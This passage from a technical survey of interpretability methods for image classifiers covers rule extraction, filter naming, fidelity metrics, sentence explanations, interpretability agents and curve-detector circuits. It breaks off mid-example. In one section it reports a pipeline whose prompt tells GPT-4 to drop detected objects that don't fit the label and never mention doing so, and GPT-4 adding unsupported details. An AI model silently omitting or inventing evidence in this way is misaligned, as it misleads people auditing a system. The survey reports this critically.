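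Sufficient sets may still be useful when their meaning is unclear. Carter and colleagues found that wrong labels often had smaller sufficient sets than correct ones, so the clerk who checks bedroom labels could start with the photographs that have the smallest sets, without looking at which pixels the sets contain.

Carter and colleagues also found that the sets had more recognisable content when they averaged the outputs of several networks or hid random pixels during training. The search procedure stayed the same, so it can't be the only source of the original fault. But hiding pixels during training also makes a network familiar with incomplete images, so that improvement fits either account. The result for averaged networks is better evidence against the individual classifiers, although it too has a simple explanation: a handful of pixels that produces a confident prediction from one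 network usually doesn't do so from the others.

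## Rules read off the network's filters

Unlike a sufficient set of pixels, which belongs to one photograph, a rule about the network's filters can apply to any photograph, because every filter responds with some strength to every image. Such a rule also refers to something inside the network, which a masking test never examines. To obtain one, a program has to convert the strength of each response to true or false, and then someone has to work out what each filter responds to, and both steps lose or add information.

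### From feature maps to a logic program

NeSyFOLD, the system that Padalkar and colleagues built, is the main example. It starts from a trained VGG16, a CNN with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, and works in five steps:

1. It runs every training image through the network and collects the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. It reduces each map to one number, the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values.
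3. It gives each filter a threshold of 0.6 × the mean + 0.7 × the standard deviation of that filter's norms over the training images. A filter whose norms average 10, with a standard deviation of 4, has a threshold of 8.8. It counts as active on images where its norm exceeds 8.8 and as inactive on the rest.
4. It enters these values in a table with one row per image and one column per filter. A rule-learning program, FOLD-SE-M, then finds rules that predict the class from the columns.
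5. It removes every layer after the last convolution and lets the rules assign the class.

FOLD-SE-M learns rules with exceptions, much as people say that birds fly unless they are penguins. It adds conditions to a rule so that the rule covers images of the right class and avoids the others. If some wrong images remain, it swaps the right and wrong images and learns a rule for the exception, which can have exceptions of its own. Two settings keep the program short. One limits how many wrong images a rule may cover for each right one, and the other sets the smallest number of images that justifies a rule. A typical result is

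```
target(X,'2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X).
```

In words, image X belongs to class 2 if filter 3 is inactive, filter 54 is active and the exception ab1 does not apply. Once the filters have names, the rule can become "bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed, unless ab1".

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) applied NeSyFOLD's forerunner, *ERIC*, to photographs of roads. ERIC adds up the absolute values in each feature map, uses the average as the threshold, and learns its rules with a decision tree. It fits the tree to the network's own labels, including its mistakes. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, it produced 25 rules with 127 conditions, which used only 33 of the 512 filters. One of the rules, with names that the researchers chose by hand, was "street if there is a crowd and no grass". Townsend and colleagues concede that no person would reason like this, but the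 rule is enough for a network that has only three kinds of place to choose from. ERIC can also chain rules through several layers, but as the researchers added layers, accuracy fell and the size of the program grew exponentially.

### What the thresholds discard

Network A shows why some of the loss is unavoidable. In the photograph with the wardrobe and the cushions, its bed response was 0.3 and its pillow response 1.5, so the sum was 0.6 and the label "bedroom". For a second photograph that differed only in having an ordinary pillow response of 1, the sum would be −0.4 and the label "kitchen". If the threshold for every map is 0.5, both photographs have the same row in the table: bed inactive, pillow active, sink inactive. Any rule set, however well learned, must give them the same label, so it must get the network's label wrong for one of them.

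Reducing each map to one number loses information as well. A six-by-six map with a single value of 6 and zeros elsewhere has an L2 norm of 6, and so does a map with a 1 in all 36 positions. The first might come from a bed in the corner and the second from a faint texture across the whole picture. ERIC's sums, 6 and 36, distinguish these two maps, but neither measure records where the response occurred. The layers that the rules replace have a separate weight for every position.

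The loss grows with the number of classes. The table gives averages over five runs on scenes from Places, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on German traffic signs. The last column comes from networks that the researchers trained further with Elite BackProp, a procedure that ties each class to a few filters that respond strongly.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions | Conditions after Elite BackProp |
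|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 28 | 12 |
| 3 rooms | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 49 | 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 26 | 7 |
| 5 rooms | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 131 | 30 |
| 10 rooms | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 131 | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 418 | 99 |

On photographs of ten kinds of room, the rules and the network disagree on more than half of the labels, so the rules hardly explain the network. Padalkar and colleagues partly blame the photographs, whose indistinct edges made it hard for the filters to learn anything useful. That can't explain the gap on traffic signs, where the network was right 98% of the time and the rules 75%. Elite BackProp raised the rules' accuracy on the signs to 85%, but with a spread of 13 percentage points between runs.

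NeSyFOLD's rules are more accurate than ERIC's on every task in the comparison, but some of this is probably due to better networks. On desert roads, driveways and highways, ERIC's rules scored 75% and its network 83.6%, while NeSyFOLD's rules scored 79% and its network 89%. Both sets of rules were therefore around nine or ten points less accurate than their networks. The difference in length is more convincing, since NeSyFOLD's rules for this task had 60 conditions and ERIC's had 176.

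If thresholding a finished network causes the loss, one remedy is to account for the thresholds during training. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, assign a few filters to each class before this training. They add a penalty that pushes those filters towards 1 on images of the class and all the others towards 0. They report that, compared with NeSyFOLD using Elite BackProp, their method improved accuracy by 9% and produced rule sets 53% smaller on average. The rules came within 3% of the original network's accuracy.

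This helps anyone who wants a readable classifier, but it doesn't help explain a network already in use. Training a filter to respond to every bedroom could also turn it into a general bedroom detector, and the rule "bedroom if the bedroom filter is active" explains very little. One of the two ways of assigning filters to classes is random, so the assignment need not reflect any concept the filter had learned.

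*Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* goes further, using rules as a vision transformer's final decision layer. The paper reports accuracy 5.14% better than the standard transformer's. To be more accurate, the rule-based model must disagree with the standard one on some images, so this result, too, concerns a new model rather than an explanation of the old one.

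### How a filter gets a name

A rule about "filter 54" is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what that filter detects, so Townsend and colleagues named filters by looking at the ten training images that activated each one most strongly. Some filters were easy to name, such as those for crowds, cars or walls. Others were harder. They named one "grey" and another, whose images had no obvious common feature, "TreesMisc".

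Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates the naming. It uses images in which people have outlined and labelled the objects and other visual concepts. For each filter, it enlarges the feature map to the size of the image and keeps the region with the strongest responses. It then compares this region with the outlines of each concept:

IoU = (pixels in both the region and the concept) / (pixels in either)

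IoU stands for intersection over union. The method adds up the intersection and union counts over the whole collection, then names the filter after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that IoU exceeds 0.04.

NeSyFOLD labels each filter using only the ten images that activate it most strongly. Padalkar and colleagues call their score IoU, but they divide the overlap by the size of the filter's region instead of the union. Suppose a filter's region has 100 pixels, 80 of them on a bed that covers 1,000 pixels. NeSyFOLD's score is 0.80, whereas the usual IoU is 80/1,020, or about 0.08. A filter that responds only to the corner of a headboard could therefore get the label "bed" with a very high score.

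Many filters respond to several things, so NeSyFOLD joins the names into one label. If a filter scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, and the permitted margin is 0.1, its label becomes "cabinets1 door1". The researchers checked the labels by looking at the part of each test image that activated the filter, and counted a label as correct if at least one of the named objects was visible there. Wider margins necessarily gave better results, because a label with more names is easier to satisfy.

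Mu and Andreas (2020) proposed compositional explanations, a more precise alternative that searches for the logical combination of concepts that best matches a filter. Suppose a filter's region covers 100 pixels, 50 of them on beds and 40 on sofas, and the collection contains 60 bed pixels and 50 sofa pixels. The IoU is 50/110, or 0.45, for "bed" and 40/110, or 0.36, for "sofa", but 90/120, or 0.75, for "bed or sofa". The search can also use "and" and "not", and it limits the formula's length because a long enough list of exceptions could fit almost anything. You can't tell from a high score whether the combination is one idea, such as soft furniture, or two unrelated ones that happen to share a filter.

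All these names describe what a filter's response coincides with in a labelled collection. If the collection has no label for warm light, network B's lamplight filter may be named after whatever object is usually lit that way, perhaps "bed". The names are also based on a filter's strongest responses, whereas in the rules a filter counts as active at much weaker ones. ERIC's threshold is the average response, and NeSyFOLD's can be lower. A filter whose ten strongest images all show beds may also pass its threshold on sofas, and those sofas will then satisfy the condition "bed" in a rule.

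POEM, a program by Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, builds its rules from such names from the start. It labels the filters, records which named concepts are active in each image, and searches for combinations of concepts that go with a particular prediction. The rules are immediately easy to read, but the program learns them from a table that includes any errors in the naming.

### Directions instead of single filters

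Sawant and Krejčí attribute mixed responses to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units and spreads each feature over several units. If so, a concept may correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of filters, and looking for one concept per filter is a mistake.

For example, suppose beds raise filters 12 and 54 equally, written (1, 1), and buses raise only filter 12, written (1, 0). Filter 12 alone can't distinguish a bed from a bus. But responses of (3, 1) can only be one part bed and two parts bus, because 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 1). Concept extraction tries to find such mixtures automatically. A common method, non-negative matrix factorisation, takes a table *A* of filter responses and looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers, so that

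A ≈ U × V

Each row of *V* is a concept direction, and *U* gives the amount of each concept in each image or patch. People still have to name the directions, usually by looking at the patches where each is strongest.

A close reconstruction of the responses can still change the prediction. In network A, a bed response of 1 and a pillow response of 0.6 give a sum of 0.2 and the label "bedroom". If the reconstruction has a pillow response of 0.45, the squared error is only about 0.02, but the sum falls to −0.1 and the label becomes "kitchen". A much larger error in a map with no weight would not affect the sum or the label.

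FACE (Bhusal et al., 2025) addresses this problem by adding a second term to the factorisation, which penalises differences between the network's class probabilities for the original responses and for the reconstructed ones. The concepts then have to preserve what the later layers use. This seems an improvement on separate rules, because the network's own later layers do the calculation and the responses remain continuous. But the extra term still rewards agreement in the output, so if the responses along two directions always rise and fall together in the images, it can't establish which direction the network's predictions depend on.

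### What a fidelity of 88% leaves open

A small example shows how much the usual figures conceal. Take 100 photographs of bedrooms and kitchens. The network labels 90 correctly, and a rule set agrees with the network on 88 and is right on 84. With only two classes, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so the three figures fix all the others:

| | Rules right | Rules wrong |
|---|---|---|
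| Network right | 81 | 9 |
| Network wrong | 3 | 7 |

The rules and the network agree on 88 photographs, including 81 of the network's correct answers and seven of its ten mistakes. The shared mistakes count in the rules' favor, because an explanation of the network should reproduce its errors. But the rules fail to reproduce nine of its correct answers.

A fidelity of 88% is less impressive than it looks, because much of the agreement comes from both classifiers being fairly accurate. Two classifiers that are right on 90% and 84% of the photographs, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16, or about 77%, of them.

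Suppose the rules depend on filter 12, which responds to beds, and that filter 31 responds to curtains but is active on exactly the same images among these 100 photographs. Replacing filter 12 with filter 31 throughout the rules changes no label, so the second rule set also agrees with the network on 88 photographs and is right on 84. If the network's later layers give weight to filter 12 and none to filter 31, only the first rule set can be faithful. Because both rule sets produce the same labels, counting matches can't distinguish them, but someone could test which filter the network uses by setting each filter's output to zero and running the network again.

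Exact duplicates like these are contrived, but filters with similar feature maps are common enough that Padalkar and Gupta group them before applying thresholds. Each rule then refers to a group instead of one arbitrarily selected member. Rule sets with the same fidelity can also fail on different photographs, so two sets that each differ from the network on 12 images could give opposite labels on as many as 24.

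Rule sets can be compared by description length. Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) use it to find rules that connect groups of units in different layers. They prefer the rules that give the shortest total description, counting both the rules and whatever the rules leave unexplained. In the example, recording 100 evenly divided labels takes 100 bits. With a rule set that is wrong about 12 of them, correcting the errors takes about 53 bits, which saves 47. Each condition in the rule set adds 10 bits, 9 to name one of 512 filters and 1 to state whether it has to be active. On this simple count, the rule set shortens the total description only if it has four conditions or fewer. This discourages long rule sets that merely memorise the images, but it doesn't distinguish between filters 12 and 31, because their rules are equally long and equally accurate.

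### Agreement with a network and its success

The usual case for fidelity assumes that agreement with a network is at least the right thing to measure. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, questions what follows from it. A stand-in can closely match a network's output and still miss the part that makes the network better than simpler models. The experiments use small networks that predict a number, not CNNs, and the stand-ins are linear models instead of rules. Fidelity here is

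λ = 1 − E[(f − g)²] / Var(f)

where *f* is the network's output and *g* the output of the linear model that best imitates it. A perfect imitation scores 1.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the stand-in imitated the network well, scoring 0.92 for fidelity. But on the same kind of scale, it scored only 0.67 for predicting the real costs, below both the network (0.87) and an ordinary linear model trained on the data (0.78).

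The ordinary linear model is by construction the best linear fit to its data, so no linear stand-in can beat it on that data. The size of the gap, 0.11, is harder to explain. If all the scores came from one sample, a gap this large would mean that a linear correction could raise the network's own score from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is implausible for insurance costs. The choice of test sample may have exaggerated the gap.

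In a second experiment, which does not depend on that gap, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes. In those areas the network predicted prices clearly better than its stand-in, but in the richest tenth the stand-in was better, even though fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups.

Fidelity is meant to measure how closely the rules match the network, so an explanation of a bad network should be bad at the task. Eshbaugh accepts that high fidelity is informative about a model's behaviour. The objection applies when someone uses the rules to explain why a network performs well, or trusts them as a replacement. In the example with 100 photographs, the network was right and the rules were wrong on nine of the 12 images where they disagreed. Anything the network does better than the rules must show up in those nine images, but the 88%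 fidelity figure doesn't show how many such images there are. Publishing all four counts would be an easy improvement.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) starts with 100 candidate rule sets and mutates and recombines them for 200 generations, keeping those that best reproduce a network's labels. It treats the network as a black box, so the rules refer to the inputs rather than to filters. The networks are small and the data are medical tables, so the results may not carry over to images.

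A second objective, which rewards fewer conditions, made the rule sets much shorter. On breast-cancer data, with the network trained on the middle 80% of cases, the average fell from 38.6 conditions to 1.5. The shorter rules were as accurate as the longer ones, at 94.7% on new cases from the middle range. The network classified all of these cases correctly, so the rules' fidelity to it was also 94.7%.

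On the remaining cases, which had unusually high or low values, the network was right 75.9% of the time and the short rules 92.5%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules capture general principles and are less prone to fit noise. They may well be right, and a hospital might prefer the rules as a classifier. But given these accuracies, the rules and the network must disagree on at least 16.6% of the unusual cases, so the rules are a poor guide to what the network will do there. The rules weren't always more accurate. When the network had trained on the middle 95%, it was right on 98.7% of the remaining cases and the short rules on 93.0%.

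### Checking a rule for every input

Fidelity concerns a collection of images, and a rule that has held on all of them may fail on the next one. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, asks how hard it is to rule this out. A rule in this sense has the form

φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)) for every input x

where φ is a condition on the input and ψ a condition on the network's output. For networks that replace negative values with 0, as most CNNs do, deciding whether such a rule holds is co-NP-complete, the same level of difficulty as checking an abductive explanation.

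The proof turns a famously hard problem, deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula, into a rule about a network. Wurm builds a network whose output, for inputs between 0 and 1, reaches 1 only if such a choice exists. The rule "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A method that quickly checked any rule on any network could therefore quickly solve any such problem. Checking whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it determines the output for every input, is at least as hard.

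This result is about the worst case, and its proof shows that the difficulty lies in finding which units pass their values on and which output 0. Once that is known for every unit, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. But 20 units have up to 1,048,576 combinations of these two states, and CNNs have far more units.

Prophecy, which Gopinath, Converse, Păsăreanu and Taly presented in 2019, uses this structure. It records which units are on and off for each training input and uses a decision tree to find a pattern that many inputs with the same output share. The candidate rule is that the network gives this output whenever the units match the pattern. A verification program then tries to prove the rule or find a counterexample. Every unit that the rule fixes halves the number of combinations left, so a rule that fixes 15 of 20 units leaves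 at most 32. Prophecy seems to be an earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although Wurm knew of none.

This makes the rules less readable, since a pattern of 15 units has no more obvious meaning than a patch of scattered pixels. Most of the rule sets in this section also have a fidelity below 1, which means they have known counterexamples and a proof would be no use. Verification makes sense for a single rule with no known exceptions. Even then, "every input" includes grids of random colours that no camera would produce, and a rule that fails only on those might still be good enough for the clerk.

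## Reasons written as sentences

A list of rules reads like a computer program even when its filters have names. Most people would prefer a sentence, such as "classified as lakeside because it detected water in the lower half". One way to produce such a sentence is to train a language model to write text that suits the image and its class. Another is to measure which parts of the network influenced the label and put the measurements into words. The resulting sentences can look the same, but only the second method uses evidence about the network.

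### Text that fits the image and the class

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained an early system of the first kind in *Generating Visual Explanations*. They distinguished introspection, which explains how a model reached its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which explains how the visible evidence is compatible with that output ("because it has red eyes"). They chose to generate justifications because these may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

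The data were 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, with five human-written sentences for each photograph. The sentences describe the birds, but nobody had asked the writers why a bird belonged to its species or why a classifier had given it a label.

The system writes one word at a time. Its inputs are the predicted class and 8,192 numbers from the classifier's second-to-last layer. In essence, training minimises

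−log p(human sentence | image, class) − λ × E[ p(class | generated sentence) ]

The first term rewards the system for reproducing the human description. For the second, a separate program predicts the species from the generated sentence alone. The reward is the probability it assigns to the correct species, averaged over the sentences the system might generate. "This is a white bird with grey wings" adds little to this average because it fits several species, whereas a black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

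Neither term depends on how the classifier uses its features. A system trained on human descriptions of bedrooms would learn to mention beds and pillows even when explaining network B, which responds only to lamplight. The system would receive B's internal values, but training would penalise it for mentioning lamplight whenever the human description didn't.

Hendricks and colleagues also gave their system wrong labels. Given a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a much more colourful bird, it described colours that were not in the picture. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 images, with 1 as the best rank. The full system averaged 2.78. A version that received only the species name, without the image, averaged 2.92, so the experts ranked its sentences nearly as high as the full system's. A version that received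 only the image averaged 3.11.

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, tried to remove attributes that are typical of the class but missing from the image. Their program generates 100 candidate sentences, splits each into phrases such as "red beak", and uses another model to find the region that best matches each phrase. A "phrase-critic" then scores the whole sentence. To train it, the researchers paired correct descriptions with altered ones, in which "red head" might become "black head", and minimised

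max(0, score of altered sentence − score of correct sentence + 1)

This loss reaches zero only when the correct sentence scores at least one point higher than the incorrect one. The program discards candidates that are not fluent and keeps the highest-scoring one that remains. When people checked the sentences against 2,000 images, every phrase was correct in roughly 60% of the sentences chosen with the critic, compared with about 52% without the critic. In one failure, the program described a black beak as red because the bird was holding a red fruit.

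Grounding makes the sentences more accurate about the picture, but it doesn't test the classifier. Network B's lamplit bedroom contains a bed, so the critic would accept "bedroom because there is a bed". The system's contrasts have the same limitation. It can write that a bird is not a red-faced cormorant because it lacks a long flat bill. It finds that reason by looking for the cormorant attribute that fits the photograph worst, without ever running the classifier on a bird with a different bill.

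Vision-language models, which take both images and text, now write more fluent justifications. *CAuSE* (2025) warns that prompting these models can produce plausible explanations that aren't guaranteed to be faithful. Its method instead generates text starting from the hidden state of the classifier being explained. The paper reports much better results than prompting on all its metrics. But the bird system also had access to internal values, so that access can't be enough by itself to guarantee faithfulness.

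*Believing without Seeing* (2025) considers users who cannot check the image, such as blind people. It finds that existing scores for explanations are poorly calibrated to whether the model's prediction is right. It proposes replacements, one of which, visual fidelity, measures how well an explanation reflects the image. Such a score could protect users from invented details, but like grounding, it doesn't test what the model based its prediction on.

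### Sentences assembled from measurements

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, start from the network instead. They explain ResNet18, an 18-layer CNN, in four steps:

1. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the predicted class and works backwards through the network, dividing the output among the units that contributed to it. The program keeps the ten filters with the largest shares.
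2. An automatic captioner called MILAN names each filter from the training images that activate it most strongly.
3. The program divides each filter's feature map into a three-by-three grid and records the cells where the response exceeds half its maximum.
4. GPT-4 receives the class, the names and the positions, and turns them into a short text.

For one photograph of a lake, the text cites water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, walkways at the bottom and "items with straight features". The positions are approximate, since "lower half" means the lower two rows of the grid, or two-thirds of the picture.

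The last step can add reasons or remove them. Annotators who compared the texts with GPT-4's input found unsupported information in 8% and important omissions in 44%. With Llama 3 70B, an open model, the figures were 46% and 64%. In one text about a volcano, GPT-4 wrote that the network had detected a gusher of water, "which could be interpreted as lava". GPT-4 seems to have added the lava to make a water filter fit the class.

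Some omissions are deliberate, because GPT-4's prompt requires it to leave out detected objects that don't fit the class and never to mention having done so. The prompt's example is a filter for animal heads when the label is "dentist". But if such a filter really influenced that label, someone looking for faults needs to know about it. If MILAN had named network B's lamplight filter "sunsets", GPT-4 could follow this instruction and omit the only true reason for the label "bedroom".

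Wojciechowski and colleagues tested their texts against those of an image captioner (*Show, Attend and Tell*) and NLX-GPT, which answers questions about images and explains its answers. In the covering test, annotators placed white rectangles over the parts of the image that each text gave as reasons, covering up to half the image. In the opposite test, they covered everything except those parts. In the filter test, they read a text and chose up to five filters from a list of the names MILAN had given them, and the researchers switched those filters off.

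| Measure | Captioner | NLX-GPT | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed, cited regions covered | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Label changed, everything else covered | 80% | 84% | 66% |
| Label changed, chosen filters off | 20% | 19% | 66% |
| Convincing (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 4.32 | 3.65 | 3.71 |

The pipeline's texts led people to regions and filters that mattered. Switching off the chosen filters lowered the probability of the original class by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for the other systems.

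The comparison favours the pipeline, however. Its texts are longer and name more places, so annotators may have covered more of the image. The reported results also don't include rectangles placed at random. In the filter test, the pipeline's texts contain the names on the list, so annotators could match the words. That test mainly confirms that the first step found influential filters. The cited regions were usually not enough to keep the label, since covering everything else changed it in 66% of cases. The network was weak, with an accuracy of 41.4%, and its labels may have been unusually easy to change.

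The ratings come from five experts in explainable AI and five other people, who each judged 30 texts. The experts found the pipeline more convincing than the other five did (3.44 against 2.70). These ratings measure plausibility. Even the pipeline's average was only just above the middle of the scale.

### Choosing phrases by their effect

A program can also choose reasons from a list of ready-made phrases. Text-To-Concept, an earlier method, translates a classifier's features into the space used by CLIP, a model that places matching images and text close together. It then picks the phrases closest to the whole image. For one photograph labelled "cat", it returned "cushions", which were visible but a poor reason for the label.

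Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, try to isolate the relevant features first. Their method, TEXTER, finds the six units that contribute most to the class score, generates an image that activates them strongly, and picks the phrases closest to that image. For the cat, it returned "whisker spots". On ResNet-50, 83% of the generated images received the same label as the original photograph, so they preserve much of what the label depends on. But the researchers scored each method's phrases by their similarity to TEXTER's generated images. TEXTER chooses phrases in almost the same way, so its higher score was close to guaranteed.

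The same team's next method, FaithTrace, measures the effect of a phrase on the class score. As Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, define it,

influence = ∇g(z) · v

Here *z* stands for the classifier's features for the image, g(*z*) is the class score, and *v* is the unit-length direction that brings the features closer to the phrase in CLIP's space. The influence is the rate at which the score rises as the features move towards a phrase such as "orange plumage".

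On ResNet-50, FaithTrace's top phrase had a negative influence for about 4% of images, compared with 25% for TEXTER and 39% for Text-To-Concept. FaithTrace selects phrases by their influence, so its result is not independent evidence of faithfulness. The Text-To-Concept figure is more informative because its phrases were chosen for matching the picture, yet they often pointed in a direction that lowered the score they were meant to explain.

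A feature can have a high influence without contributing to the prediction. Suppose network A receives a photograph with no bed or sink and a pillow response of 2. Its sum is 0 + 4 − 0 − 3 = 1, so the label is "bedroom". Moving the features towards "bed" raises the sum at a rate of 2, the same rate as for "pillow", although there is no bed in the picture. Influence measures what would raise the score. In this simple sum, we can calculate what each object contributed by multiplying its weight by its response, which gives 4 for the pillow and 0 for the bed.

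FaithTrace may still be a good source of hypotheses. For a photograph of a jay that a classifier had labelled "little blue heron", it returned "wetland habitat", and most of the training images of that heron show wetlands. A natural next test would be to run the classifier on the same jay edited into a garden. Yamauchi and colleagues criticise region-masking tests because "snake body" and "scaly texture" cover nearly the same pixels. An edit that smoothed the scales but kept the body would avoid that problem.

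### Agents that run experiments

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that automates such edits. SAIA uses the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to propose what a vision model relies on. It can run the vision model on any image, retrieve the images with the highest scores, and generate or edit others. To test whether a vase detector relies on flowers, for example, it can compare the detector's scores for vases with and without them. Once it reaches a conclusion, it generates new images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. If the two groups' scores don't differ clearly enough, it revises the conclusion, for up to ten rounds.

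The researchers built 130 models whose scores depended on known attributes, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from beaches. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than those of earlier agents that didn't revise their conclusions. The researchers also built ten models that each depended on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of five models that required both, but in only one of five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one sufficient reason.

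SAIA also examined models already in use, and reported that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These are global rationales, so they don't establish why a particular image received its score. A generated image of a teacher outside a classroom may also differ in clothes or posture, which could also affect the score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that poor generated images and the language model's biases can mislead the agent. The agent's descriptions were less accurate for models with deliberately unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores when the wearer is a man.

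Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, likewise use generated images and a language model to write reports on a classifier's general behaviour, without using its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that checking whether an agent reproduces an earlier analysis can hide that it memorised the analysis or relied on superficial cues. Testing agents on newly built models reduces the risk of memorisation, but an agent could still guess that teachers go with classrooms before running any experiments. The evidence for a written explanation therefore comes from the measured scores.

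### Changing what the sentence cites

The most direct way to tell a justification from a measured reason is to change what the sentence cites, then compare the new label and sentence with the originals. For example, the reason given for labelling an image of a lamplit room "bedroom" might be "because there is a bed". Editing out the bed but leaving the pillow and lamps lowers network A's sum from 1 to −1 and changes its label to "kitchen", so the sentence gave a real reason for A's label. Network B's sum stays at 2 and its label is still "bedroom", so the sentence did not give a real reason for B's label.

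The new sentence alone would not reveal this. A well-grounded justification system would detect that the bed was gone and output "because there is a pillow" for network B. That text would correctly reflect the change in the picture but still be false as a description of the network. If the filter is named correctly, a sentence assembled from B's filters should give warm light as a reason. Changing the lamplight to daylight would then lower B's sum to −2 and change its label, and the sentence should no longer mention warm light.

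Because a network may need only one of several cited features, the test should also remove them together. Editing can disturb the image in other ways, so the researcher should also make a change of similar size to something the sentence doesn't cite, for comparison.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automate much of this test for models that explain their own answers. Their program extracts the visual concepts from an explanation, edits them in the image, and scores whether the new answer and explanation are consistent with the change. On 120 questions about images, they found substantial gaps in faithfulness across several models. They did not test separate CNN classifiers, but the same procedure could use a label from a CNN and a sentence from any system that explains that CNN.

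Wojciechowski and colleagues come close to this test for a CNN. When they covered parts of the images and ran the pipeline again, on average 78% of the filters behind the text changed. This shows that the text responds to the image, but it doesn't show that the right reasons disappeared, because covering the cited regions usually changed the label too, and a text about a new label should cite different filters. A finer test on the lake photograph would replace only the water. The word "water" should then disappear from the text, and the score for "lakeside" should fall more than it does after a similar change to the sky, which the text didn't cite.

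## Circuits traced through the weights

Replacing the water in a photograph can show that a network's label depends on the water, but not how the network detects water. To explain that, researchers have to look at the weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a part of the network made up of features and the weights connecting them. A feature here is a property of the image that a filter, or a fixed mixture of filters, responds to.

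The final layer of network A is a very small circuit in which bed, pillow and sink feed into the bedroom score with weights of 2, 2 and −3. In a real network, someone has to find out what each filter responds to and then explain how the weights produce that response.

The best-known attempt to trace circuits through a CNN's weights concerns InceptionV1, a 2014 network that classifies ImageNet photographs. One of its early layers, mixed3b, contains ten filters that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. The network was not explicitly trained to detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study these filters partly because many researchers doubted that filters had clear meanings, and because curves are easy to draw and vary.

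### The evidence that one filter detects curves

Much of the detailed evidence concerns a single filter, number 379. The researchers began with feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the filter's response. For filter 379 this method always produced curves, even when the program also had to make the images differ from one another. Olah and colleagues regard this as causal evidence, because the program added everything in the images to increase the response. However, the images show only what the filter responds to most, and it could still respond weakly to something quite different.

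The researchers then looked at real photographs, where filter 379 responds in only 11% of cases. Its strongest responses come from clear curves in the right orientation, and weaker ones from curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Many of the top images show clocks, so someone judging from those images alone might call the filter a clock detector. To rule out that explanation, the researchers multiplied each response in the previous layer by its weight into filter 379. The filter adds up these products before the network replaces negative totals with 0, so each product is an exact contribution to the sum. The contributions came from the curves in the images.

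Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the filter's responses, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. The groups corresponded well to different strengths of response. But strong responses are rare, and weak ones are common enough to add up. One image with a response of 500 adds as much to the filter's total output as fifty images with a response of 10. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of that total.

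Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. When they traced the contributions in supposedly unrelated images, they found that many contained faint curves Cammarata had missed. They may be right, but 45% is a lot to attribute to errors and noise, and only one person labelled the images.

Drawings allowed more control. Some simple drawn curves produced responses 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The filter tolerated a wide range of radii and changes in colour and brightness, and it responded less to sharp angles than to rounded ones, as a curve detector should. But barely visible changes in a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations.

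Finally, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that activated the curve detectors. As one detector's response faded, the response of the detector for the next orientation rose, so the ten filters seem to detect rotated versions of the same shape. Their orientations are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps that the researchers explained partly by "double curve" filters, which respond to two orientations each.

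### From earlier curves to later ones

All this describes what filter 379 responds to. The circuit claim goes further and describes how the response arises. According to Olah and colleagues, the curve detectors in mixed3b depend mainly on line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each earlier detector to each later one. A simplified grid, with invented numbers, might look like this for two detectors that both prefer an arch:

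```
 0  0  0  0  0
-1  2  2  2 -1
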